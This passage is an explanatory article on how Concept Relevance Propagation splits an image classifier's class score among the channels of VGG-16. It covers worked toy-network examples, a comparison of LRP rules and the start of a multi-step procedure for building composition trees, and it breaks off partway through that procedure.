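# How the concepts of an image classifier are composed of lower-layer channels

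## Channels, concepts and relevance in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns one score for each category on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "Northern Flicker". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute these scores in a sequence of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. Training, not a programmer, determines how the numbers are combined, by adjusting millions of weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs. The finished network classifies well, but how it does so is hard to understand.

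Researchers often find that parts of an image classifier's later layers respond to things like fur or eyes, while parts of its early layers respond to edges and textures. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for showing, one image at a time, how a network builds its response to a concept such as fur out of simpler responses. The method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), needs a unit inside the network that can stand for a concept and a rule for dividing a class score among the units that produced it.

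### Layers, filters and channels

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small templates, called filters, over this grid. VGG-16, a widely used classifier, has sixteen layers of weights, thirteen of them convolutional, and about 138 million weights. A filter in its first layer covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and holds 27 weights, one for each colour value of each pixel. At every position, the layer multiplies each value in the patch by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A function called the ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, which is large where the patch matches the pattern of the weights.

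The output of one filter at one position is a neuron. The outputs of one filter at all positions in the image form a channel. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters and therefore 64 channels. The output of a convolutional layer is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth, where the depth is the number of channels. Much of the literature uses "filter" and "channel" interchangeably, since each filter produces one channel.

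The second layer works the same way, except that its input is the first layer's 64 channels instead of the three colours. Each of its filters covers 3 × 3 positions in all 64 channels and so has 576 weights. A channel in this layer is literally composed of the channels below, because its value at each position is a weighted sum of nearby values in all of them, with negative results set to zero. Between some of the convolutional layers, VGG-16 has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block of a channel, halving the height and width of the grid.

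The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect its activation. In VGG-16, it measures 3 × 3 pixels in the first convolutional layer and 5 × 5 in the second, and it grows in larger steps after each pooling layer. In the last convolutional layer it measures 196 × 196 pixels, in an image of 224 × 224. A neuron in the first layer can therefore respond to nothing bigger than an edge or a patch of colour, while a neuron in the last convolutional layer can respond to a whole animal. The receptive field is only an outer limit, so even when it measures 196 × 196 pixels, a small spot inside it may account for the neuron's activation.

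Papers on this subject refer to layers by their names in the software. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, which defines VGG-16 in a common programming library, stores the convolutional part of the network as a list called `features`. Convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers are each numbered, starting from 0, so `features.0` is the first convolution, `features.1` is its ReLU, and `features.2` is the second convolution. The thirteenth and last convolution is `features.28`, which has 512 channels on a grid of 14 × 14 positions, or 100,352 neurons. The two convolutions directly below it, `features.26` and `features.24`, also have 512 channels each, and there is no pooling between the three. Each filter in `features.28` has 4,608 weights, nine for each of the 512 channels of `features.26`, so any of those channels can contribute to the filter's output.

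A layer name identifies a particular layer only within an exact version of the network. One version of VGG-16 adds batch normalisation, a step that rescales the outputs of each channel, after every convolution, so each convolution takes up three numbers in the list of layers instead of two. In that version the last convolution is `features.40`, and `features.28` is one of the rescaling steps. In the smaller VGG-11 with batch normalisation, `features.28` is a pooling layer, according to the list printed in *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, from the documentation of Zennit, the software library on which the CRP code builds. Achtibat and colleagues use VGG-16 both with and without batch normalisation. In one of their examples, `features.30` is the tenth convolution, three below the top, although its number is higher than 28. ResNets, another family of networks, have layer names such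 as `layer3.0.conv2`, for the second convolution in the first block of the third stage.

### Why a channel can stand for a concept

A concept, in this literature, is a visual property that a person can recognise in what some part of the network responds to. The reason to look for concepts in channels is that a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that measures a pattern in the top left corner measures the same pattern in the bottom right. The 196 neurons of one channel in `features.28` differ only in where they measure, so it makes sense to treat them as one unit and to read the channel as a map of where in the image its pattern occurs and how strongly. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from all neurons of the layer below, there are no positions to group, and each neuron is its own unit.

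Achtibat and colleagues write that, because the weights are shared, "it can be assumed" that each channel, or each group of channels that are active together, encodes one concept. Elsewhere in the paper, they introduce the one-to-one match between channels and concepts as a simplification.

The idea that each channel encodes a single concept is an assumption, and shared weights do not prove it. They ensure that a channel computes the same weighted sum at every position, but people may not have a single word for whatever makes that sum large. A sum over thousands of weights can be large for more than one reason, and some channels, called polysemantic channels, do respond to several unrelated concepts. A concept can also be spread over several channels, and the CRP paper acknowledges that sets of filters generally carry concepts.

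The evidence for the assumption is observational. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which single units responded to recognisable things without being trained to do so. Units in lower layers responded to textures and edges, and units in higher layers responded to objects. In one case, units responded to the same concept in a photograph, in a cartoon and as a written word. Achtibat and colleagues also warn that the meaning given to a unit often depends on who is interpreting it. Their second warning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter the prediction. This research suggests that networks may use features that people cannot perceive.

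How much a false assumption matters depends on what the method is used for. The relevance calculation set out below works for any channel, whether or not anybody can name what it encodes. If channel 102 encodes a mixture of things, the amount of relevance it passes to channel 7 of the layer below stays the same, and only the description of one concept as made of another becomes wrong.

### What a heatmap leaves open

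The usual explanation of a single prediction is a heatmap, also called an attribution map. It is a picture the same size as the image, and its colours mark how much each pixel counted towards the score. Achtibat and colleagues show one for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The strongest colours lie on the bird's head, above all on its black eye and a red stripe. A viewer can see where the decisive pixels are, but cannot tell from the heatmap whether the stripe counted because it is red, because it is a stripe, or both. The same is true of the blackness and roundness of the eye. A viewer also cannot easily judge from the colours how much the head contributed compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other bird species are little help, since they too almost always mark the head or the upper body.

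The gap is clearer in the same paper's second example, a network that sorts portraits into age groups. It puts three people into the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps mark the region of the eyes. Since the region is the same but the age groups differ, the network must have picked up something different there each time, and the heatmaps don't show what it was.

Drawing the heatmap better would not remove this limitation, because a heatmap has only one number per pixel. A pixel on the red stripe is part of a colour, an edge and a texture at once. Each of these may activate a different channel and affect the class score by a different route, but the heatmap adds the contributions from all the routes into that one number.

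A viewer can recover some of the missing information by comparing images. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) did this with heatmaps from an older type of classifier, which used statistics of small image patches. Their person detector gave high scores to faces and hands. From the heatmap for a picture of a woman who had turned her face away from the camera, they concluded that hair alone did not count. Their cat detector gave false positive scores to some wood and plaster that resembled cat fur in texture and colour, and they took this as a sign that certain fur textures were what mattered. Both readings are plausible, but they are people's interpretations of a handful of examples, and someone else might have picked out colour instead of texture.

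Explanations such as heatmaps are local, meaning that they concern one prediction, while global explanations concern the whole model. The most common kind of global explanation collects or synthesises images that strongly activate each channel. The result is a catalogue of patterns that the network can detect. It may well include red spots, but it does not show whether they contributed to the classification of a particular woodpecker image, or which other patterns they combined with. Combining the two kinds of explanation requires a local method that scores the channels inside the network as well as the pixels.

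Many local methods do not score hidden channels. Some repeatedly cover parts of the image and record how the classifier's score changes. Others fit a simple substitute, such as a linear model, to the network's behaviour around one image. Both need many runs of the network for a single explanation. The substitute has none of the network's hidden channels to score, and although researchers could in principle perturb inner layers too, they usually perturb only the input. Methods that work backwards through the layers have to score every hidden neuron to reach the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues remark that most earlier work ignored these intermediate scores because a neuron's score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the neuron responds to.

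### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

CRP takes its backward calculation from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method that Bach and colleagues introduced. The easiest way into it is a linear model, in which dividing up a score is trivial. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, an application of LRP to the way people walk, starts from this case. A linear model computes its score for class $c$ as

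$$f_c(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i w_{ic}\,x_i + b_c$$

and the part that input $i$ played in the score is simply the term $w_{ic}x_i$. A deep network is not linear. Each of its convolutional layers is, however, up to the ReLU at the end, and LRP therefore makes the same kind of division one layer at a time, starting from the top.

Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in some layer and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above. Leaving biases aside for the moment, the network computes

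$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(z_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. The quantity $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$. Suppose that neuron $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$, its share of the class score. LRP divides this share among the inputs of $j$ in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Bach and colleagues call $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ a message from $j$ to $i$. An input that supplied three quarters of $z_j$ gets three quarters of $R_j$. Since neuron $i$ usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, it receives a message from each of them, and its own relevance is their sum:

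$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Once $R_i$ is known for every neuron in the layer, the same two steps give the relevances in the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap.

The calculation starts with the score of the class being explained. The output neuron for that class receives its own score as relevance, and all other outputs receive zero. The score is the value before the softmax, the final function that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Achtibat and colleagues use handwritten digits to illustrate why the calculation is restricted to one class. When they start from the output for one digit, the sign of a pixel's relevance shows whether the pixel counts for or against that digit, but the sign loses this meaning when they start from all ten outputs at once, because the ten maps are superimposed.

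From these definitions it follows that no relevance appears or disappears between layers:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

The last step holds because the contributions $z_{ij}$ add up to $z_j$ by definition. This property, called conservation, gives relevance the same unit as the class score and makes neurons in different layers comparable. For example, a channel with relevance 3 accounts for three tenths of a score of 10, whichever layer it belongs to.

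Convolution and the ReLU need no special treatment. Most pairs of neurons in a convolutional layer are not connected, so their $z_{ij}$ is zero and no relevance passes between them. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. A neuron whose sum the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance from that layer. A channel's relevance is the sum of its neurons' relevance over all positions, which for `features.28` reduces 100,352 numbers to 512.

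### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how the rule behaves. It has three lower channels A, B and C, two upper channels P and Q, and one class score. To keep the arithmetic short, each channel has a single position. For a certain image the lower channels have the activations A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3, and the network computes:

$$P = 1.5A + B = 3 + 1 = 4$$
$$Q = B + C = 1 + 3 = 4$$
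$$\text{score} = P + 1.5\,Q = 4 + 6 = 10$$

All the sums are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The backward calculation begins with the score of 10. P contributed 4 to it and Q contributed 6, so their relevances are 4 and 6. The calculation then divides P's relevance between A and B. A supplied 3 of the 4 units that make up P, and B supplied 1, so A receives a message of 3 and B a message of 1. It divides Q's relevance of 6 in the same way. B supplied a quarter of Q and C three quarters, so B receives 1.5 and C receives 4.5.

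| Lower channel | Activation | Message from P | Message from Q | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The total is 10 in each of the three layers, as conservation requires. The example also shows that relevance differs from activation. P and Q have the same activation, 4, but Q has more relevance because it has a larger weight in the class score. B has half the activation of A but nearly as much relevance, because B feeds both upper channels and A feeds only one.

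The last column gives B's relevance as 2.5, the sum of 1 that came through P and 1.5 that came through Q, but the total no longer shows these two parts. In ordinary LRP, every neuron in every layer adds up its messages in this way before passing relevance on, so the heatmap of the Northern Flicker merges the redness of the stripe with its shape.

### Positive and negative relevance

Every number in the toy network is positive because all its weights are positive. In a real network, both weights and relevance can be positive or negative. Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

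Suppose that B inhibits P, so that P = 1.5A − B = 2, with everything else as before. The score falls to 2 + 6 = 8, and P's relevance is now 2. P's message to A is (3/2) × 2 = 3, and its message to B is (−1/2) × 2 = −1. A receives more relevance than P has, and B's negative message offsets the excess. B still gets 1.5 from Q, so its relevance is 0.5, and the layer's relevances add up to 3 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 8. B works against the class through P and, somewhat more strongly, for it through Q, but a reader who saw only the 0.5 would think B hardly mattered.

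The sign of the relevance also carries over from one layer to the next. If Q counted against the class and had negative relevance, then C, which drives Q up, would also have negative relevance, and an input that held Q down would receive a positive message. A channel can therefore have positive relevance for "dog" because it suppresses something that counts as evidence against "dog".

An experiment by Bach and colleagues produced both positive and negative relevance in a setting where the right answer is roughly known. They trained a classifier, again of the older type, on small artificial images. An image counted as positive if it contained at least one polygon, with or without circles, and as negative if it was empty or contained only circles. The training labels did not include the positions of the shapes. In a larger test picture, pixels near polygons received positive relevance, those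 near circles weakly negative relevance, and those far from any shape values close to zero.

Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible result. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of dividing a neuron's relevance according to the absolute size of the contributions, ignoring their signs. In the altered toy network, where P has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contribute 3 and −1, A would then get 1.5 and B would get 0.5. The total is still 2, but B, whose contribution is negative, now appears to support the class. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy, including the proportional rule. The best argument for the proportional rule is that it gives the obvious answer for a linear model.

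In practice even the total is only approximate. Most neurons have a bias, and the bias takes its share. If P in the original toy network had a bias of 1, it would come to 5 and the score to 11. P would then pass 3 to A and 1 to B, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. For a neuron with bias $b_j$, now included in $z_j$, the messages add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

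A second loss comes from the stabiliser $\varepsilon$, a small constant that Bach and colleagues add to the denominator (or subtract when $z_j$ is negative). It limits the size of the fractions, which become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ is close to zero. For example, a neuron with contributions of 3 and −2.9 has $z_j = 0.1$, so the basic rule multiplies its relevance by 30 for one input and by −29 for the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factors shrink to 15 and −14.5. These add up to 0.5, so half of the neuron's relevance is lost, and a larger $\varepsilon$ would increase the loss.

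Bach and colleagues also describe a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, and later authors have added more rules. Achtibat and colleagues follow the current recommendation to use different rules in different parts of the network, because this gives more stable heatmaps. A channel's relevance in a published example therefore depends on the choice of rules as well as on the network and the image.

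## How one channel's relevance is divided among the channels below it

Ordinary LRP adds together the relevance that reaches a channel by different routes. In the toy network, for example, it combined the 1 that B received from P with the 1.5 from Q. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps such parts separate. At a given layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen ones to zero and then continues the LRP calculation. Any relevance that reaches the layer below must then have come through the chosen channels.

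Achtibat and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute published CRP in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The institute's web page, *Concept Relevance Propagation*, describes the method as an extension of LRP. CRP can draw a separate heatmap for each concept in an image by continuing the calculation down to the pixels. If the calculation stops one layer below the chosen channel instead, it shows how much each channel in that layer contributed to the chosen one.

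### Masking the backward calculation

LRP already has one mask, at the top of the network, where it sets every output except that of the explained class to zero. For class $y$ and an image $\mathbf{x}$, the starting relevances are

$$R_j^L(\mathbf{x}\mid y) = \delta_{jy}\, f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

where $L$ is the output layer and $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the score of output $j$. The symbol $\delta_{jy}$, the Kronecker delta, is 1 if $j$ and $y$ are the same and 0 if they differ. CRP applies the same kind of mask to hidden layers.

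The condition set $\theta$ lists the class and the channels through which relevance may flow. Let $\theta_l$ be the list for layer $l$, and let $\theta$ stand for the conditions that CRP has already applied in the layers above. The message from neuron $j$ in layer $l$ to neuron $i$ in the layer below is then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}^{(l-1,\,l)}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta\cup\theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\sum_{c\,\in\,\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\cdot R_j^l(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)$$

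The fraction is the same as in ordinary LRP. The sum runs over every entry on the list and equals 1 if $j$ is on it and 0 otherwise. CRP therefore changes which neurons pass on their relevance, but not the proportions in which a neuron divides it.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron has a channel and a position. The mask depends only on the channel, so a channel on the list passes on relevance from all of its positions. If a layer has no list, all its channels pass on their relevance, as in LRP.

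The condition set $\theta = \{L:\{\text{dog}\},\; l:\{\text{fur}\}\}$ selects the part of the dog score that came through the fur channel, where the words stand for the index numbers of an output and a channel. Summing the relevance of all pixels under this condition set gives the fur channel's total contribution. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found a larger total for fur than for a channel that responds to eyes. The eye is more conspicuous in the ordinary heatmap because the eye channel's relevance is concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur channel's is spread over much more of the image.

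In software, the mask is a block of zeros and ones that the program multiplies by the relevances during the backward pass. Computing a separate heatmap for each of the 512 channels in one layer of VGG-16 took 11.6 seconds on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. A separate implementation, documented in Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, lets the user name the channels or ask for the *n* most relevant ones, and returns one heatmap for each. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula beyond classifiers, to networks that outline or locate objects.

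### Why conditions act as OR and AND

A condition set can name several channels in one layer, and it can have lists for several layers. Achtibat and colleagues compare several channels within a layer to a logical OR, and lists in different layers to a logical AND. Applying the LRP formula twice shows why. If $k$ is a neuron two layers above $i$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j\sum_k \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\cdot R_k$$

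Each term belongs to one route through the network, from $k$ through $j$ to $i$. In a network whose layers form a simple sequence, such as VGG-16, every route passes through exactly one neuron in each layer. Masking a layer keeps the terms whose routes pass through a channel on the list and sets the others to 0.

If the list for one layer includes both P and Q, a route is kept if it passes through P or Q. If two layers have lists, each term has two such factors, and their product is 1 only if the route passes through a listed channel in each of those layers.

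In the toy network, listing P and Q together gives the ordinary relevances of 3, 2.5 and 4.5, because they are the only upper channels. Listing P in the upper layer and B in the lower layer leaves 1, the part of B's relevance that came through P. Listing P and C leaves 0, because C does not feed P.

A condition such as "dog AND fur" measures how much of the dog score came through the fur channel, not whether the photograph shows a dog and fur. OR adds the relevance of the listed channels, so positive and negative values can cancel. If one channel has a relevance of 3 and another has −3, their total is 0, although each has a considerable effect on the score.

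### Adding up the messages between two channels

The messages so far run between single neurons, while composition concerns whole channels. Let $n$ run over the neurons of the upper channel $j$, one for each position, and let $m$ run over the neurons of the lower channel $i$. Adding up all the messages between them gives the edge relevance:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{m\in i}\,\sum_{n\in j} \frac{z_{mn}}{z_n}\,R_n$$

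Between one channel of `features.28` and one of `features.26` in VGG-16, with their 14 × 14 grids and 3 × 3 filters, the edge relevance is a sum of 1,600 messages. (It would be 1,764 if the positions at the border of the grid had nine neighbours like the rest.)

A program can get all 512 edge relevances from a single masked step instead of computing these messages one by one. It sets the relevance of every channel except $j$ to zero, so the only messages that reach the lower layer come from $j$. Summing each lower channel's relevance over its positions then gives the edge relevance for that channel.

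To find the composition of channel $j$, Achtibat and colleagues rank the lower channels by edge relevance and keep the top few. They note that reversing the order would put first the channels that support $j$ least or count against it. Summing the relevance over only part of the image, such as the positions around a bird's head, gives a ranking for that part.

In the toy network, putting P on the list gives A an edge relevance of 3, B an edge relevance of 1 and C an edge relevance of 0. Yet C is the most active lower channel and the most relevant one for the class, with a relevance of 4.5, all of which comes through Q. The lower channel that ranks first for a class can therefore rank last for a particular channel above it.

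A tree drawn by picking the most relevant channels of each layer and connecting them would put C under P, although there is no connection between the two. In VGG-16 this mistake would be harder to notice, because every channel of `features.28` takes input from every channel of `features.26`. A line between any two of them would look plausible, even if very little relevance passed along it.

### What the class can change

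A channel's decomposition depends on the class that the calculation starts from, but only in one way. The messages from a neuron are proportional to its relevance, so the formula for edge relevance can be rearranged. Let

$$s_i(n) = \sum_{m\in i}\frac{z_{mn}}{z_n}$$

be the fraction of neuron $n$'s value that came from lower channel $i$. Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{n\in j} s_i(n)\,R_n$$

The image and the network's weights determine the fractions $s_i(n)$, which are the same for every class. Only $R_n$, the relevance of the upper channel at each position, depends on the class, and it acts as a weight on that position. If a channel has a single position, as P does in the toy network, the percentages are also the same for every class. P divides its relevance between A and B in the ratio 3 to 1 whether that relevance is 4 or 400.

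When a channel is active at more than one position, the percentages can change with the class. Suppose that a channel is equally active at two positions. On the left, all of its input comes from a lower channel for feathers, and on the right, all of it comes from a lower channel for branches. For one class, the channel has a relevance of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, so the feather channel receives 3 of the 4 units, or 75%. For another class, the relevance is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the feather channel receives 25%. The image, the activations and the weights into the channel are the same in both cases. The percentages therefore describe which of the channel's inputs mattered for a class, which is narrower than what makes the channel respond.

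CRP can also start from the channel's own activation instead of the class, which shows what makes the channel respond. Achtibat and colleagues set the relevance of each neuron in the chosen channel to its activation, and that of all other neurons in the layer to zero. Feathers and branches then receive 50% each, because the two positions are equally active. Under the proportional rule, the neuron's relevance cancels the denominator, so each message equals the contribution $z_{ij}$. The edge relevance is then the total amount that the lower channel added to the upper one.

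A reader of a published composition needs to know which of the two starting points it used. The CRP paper does not make this entirely clear for its trees. Its instructions for building them use condition sets that specify the channels but no class, yet the accompanying text describes the result as specific to the prediction.

If the channel has a relevance of 3 on the left and −1 on the right, its total is 2, and feathers receive 150% of that and branches −50%. If its relevance is negative at every position, the ranking reverses, and the lower channel that contributed most comes last. The sign of the relevance can also change with the class. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responds to the layout of keyboard keys and has positive relevance for "laptop" in pictures of laptops, but negative relevance for "remote control" in pictures of remote controls.

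The layers above the channel determine how much two classes can differ in their weights. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for separate positions, so one class can rely mainly on the left side of a channel and another on the right. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions before it computes the class scores. Under the proportional rule, the relevance of a channel just below this averaging step is proportional to its activation at every position, whatever the class. Changing the class multiplies all of these relevances by the same number, so the percentages stay the same and equal those obtained by starting from the channel's own activation.

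### When contributions cancel

The LRP rules differ most when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which is when the proportional rule gives extreme results. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, one contributing +5 and the other −4. The contributions sum to 1, so the inputs receive messages of +5 and −4 under the proportional rule.

The ε-rule is the proportional rule with the stabiliser ε in the denominator. With ε = 0.25, the denominator is 1.25, and the messages shrink to +4 and −3.2. They add up to only 0.8 because relevance is no longer conserved once ε differs from zero, as *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) points out. In practice, ε is usually far smaller. Julia-XAI uses one millionth, which has almost no effect unless the sum in the denominator is very close to zero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks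 with the Package innsight* (2023) warns that numerical inconsistencies can occur in very deep networks even with the stabiliser.

The αβ-rule divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha-\beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ is the sum of all positive contributions to $j$. The terms with a superscript minus are defined the same way for negative contributions. Contributions cannot cancel in either denominator, because each denominator sums only numbers of the same sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs receive +2 and −1.

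With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part drops out, which leaves the z⁺-rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\,R_j$$

The input that contributed +5 now receives all of the relevance, and the one that contributed −4 receives none. The flat rule ignores the contributions and gives each connected input an equal share.

| Rule | Message to the input contributing +5 | Message to the input contributing −4 | Total |
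|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 4 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The network's computation is the same in every row. Researchers have chosen between the rules largely by the quality of the resulting heatmaps. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the CaffeNet network, while the z⁺-rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

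Different layers can also use different rules. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports that in 2020 Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended, as best practice, using the proportional rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. Conventions vary, though, and Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* describes the proportional rule as common in upper layers and the ε-rule as common in middle layers.

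### The rules behind the published compositions

For VGG-16 and the ResNets, Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule in all convolutional layers except the first, and the flat rule in the first. They don't use the ε-rule everywhere because, they say, its results are noisy. In a network of ReLU layers, these results closely resemble the input multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. Gradients become erratic in very deep networks. The flat rule smooths the heatmap at the pixels and makes it independent of how the colour values were rescaled.

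The z⁺-rule would not suit the pixels well anyway. It belongs to a theory called Deep Taylor Decomposition. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains that this theory uses the rule only for layers whose inputs are never negative. Activations that have passed through a ReLU meet this requirement, but rescaled colour values can be negative.

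Under this combination of rules, the flat rule affects only the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, so every edge relevance between two convolutional layers of VGG-16 comes from the z⁺-rule. A lower channel that only reduces the upper channel's activation therefore receives a message of zero, the same as a channel that has no effect on it. Where the upper channel's relevance is positive at every position, no lower channel can have a negative edge relevance, so the lowest-ranked channels are unimportant rather than opposing. Edge relevances can be negative only where the upper channel has negative relevance, meaning that it counts against the class.

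The inputs a filter suppresses can be essential to what it detects. In the first layer of a ResNet trained on birds, Achtibat and colleagues compare two channels that both respond strongly to green. The first has weights that strongly suppress red, and the second has weights that suppress blue. The second therefore also responds to yellow, and the network mainly uses it for that colour. Between hidden layers, where activations are never negative, the z⁺-rule would leave out this kind of difference.

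The choice of rule can also reverse the order of the channels that support the upper one. For example, suppose the channel with feathers on the left and a branch on the right has relevance 1 on the left and 2 on the right. On the left, feathers contribute +5 and a third channel contributes −4. On the right, the branch is the only input. Under the proportional rule, feathers receive 5 and the branch receives 2, so feathers rank first. Under the z⁺-rule, feathers receive 1 and the branch still receives 2, so the branch ranks first. The proportional rule gives feathers a large number only because another input nearly cancelled them, which is a reason to prefer the z⁺-rule here. However, the z⁺-rule gives the third channel no relevance, which leaves it out of the composition.

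Percentages from different rules are also not comparable because the rules treat the bias differently. Under the proportional rule, a positive bias absorbs some of the relevance, which is why innsight's *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, the manual page of a software package, describes the decomposition as generally an approximation. A negative bias makes the shares add up to more than 100%. For example, with a contribution of 5 and a bias of −1, the neuron's sum is 4, and the input receives 125% of the neuron's relevance. The z⁺-rule, as Achtibat and colleagues write it, has no bias in the denominator, so its shares add up to exactly 100%.

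Two networks that compute the same function can give different relevances under the same rules if they split the computation into layers differently. Achtibat and colleagues therefore first merge each batch normalisation step into a neighbouring layer, which is called canonization. The merged network produces the same class scores, but the rules now apply to one weighted sum instead of two successive operations.

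The z⁺-rule may also weaken the influence of the class. Each step of the calculation multiplies the relevances by a matrix, a table of numbers, none of which is negative under the z⁺-rule. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the product of many such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying by a rank-1 matrix always gives the same pattern, and the starting values determine only its overall size and sign. After passing down through enough of these layers, relevance would be distributed over a channel's positions in nearly the same way for every class, so the channel's percentages would hardly depend on the class.

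This is not a concern for the channels of `features.28`, because only pooling and fully connected layers lie above them. But a channel in the third convolution of VGG-16 has ten convolutional layers above it that use the z⁺-rule. However, the theorem describes a limit, and *When Explanations Lie* acknowledges that the pattern may still change after a finite number of layers.

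## Building a composition tree over several layers

Ranking the lower channels by edge relevance gives a composition one level deep. A composition tree shows the most relevant inputs of the chosen channel, then the most relevant inputs of each of those, and so on. A single backward pass to the pixels goes through every lower layer and gives the correct total relevance for each channel there. Two layers below the chosen channel, however, that total combines relevance that came through different intermediate channels, and building the tree requires the separate amounts.

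### Why one backward pass is not enough

The toy network needs one more layer to show the problem. Let U and V be two channels below A, B and C, each with an activation of 1, and let

$$A = 2U = 2, \qquad B = 0.5\,U + 0.5\,V = 1, \qquad C = 3V = 3$$

A, B and C have the same activations as before, so nothing above them changes. A pass conditioned on P still gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 1. If the same pass continues downwards, all of A's relevance goes to U, while B's is split equally between U and V. U ends up with 3.5 and V with 0.5.

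These two totals do not determine the tree, because a network with different weights can produce the same ones. Suppose that

$$A = \tfrac{5}{3}\,U + \tfrac{1}{3}\,V = 2, \qquad B = U = 1$$

A and B again have activations of 2 and 1, but relevance now reaches V only through A.

| Route | Original weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| P → A → U | 3 | 2.5 |
| P → A → V | 0 | 0.5 |
| P → B → U | 0.5 | 1 |
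| P → B → V | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total for U | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total for V | 0.5 | 0.5 |

V is a component of B in the original network but of A in the altered one. The totals alone do not distinguish the two networks.

The same point holds for channels with many positions. Let $r$ be the channel at the top of the tree, called the root, and let $R_{i\leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x}\mid r)$ be the edge relevance from an intermediate channel $j$ to a lower channel $i$, counting only relevance that came through $r$. A single pass gives only the sum over all intermediate channels:

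$$R_i(\mathbf{x}\mid r) = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x}\mid r)$$

In the upper layers of VGG-16, that sum has 512 terms.

Achtibat and colleagues solve the problem by running an additional pass for each intermediate channel, masking every other channel in its layer. In the original toy network, a pass conditioned on P and A gives 3 to U and 0 to V. A pass conditioned on P and B gives 0.5 to each.

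### The procedure and its cost

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on the image and choose the class whose score the calculation will divide.
2. Choose the root, for example the most relevant channel in an upper layer or in one region of the image.
3. Run a backward pass conditioned on the class and the root, stop one layer below the root, and sum each channel's relevance over its positions.
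4. Rank the channels of that layer and keep the top *k*.
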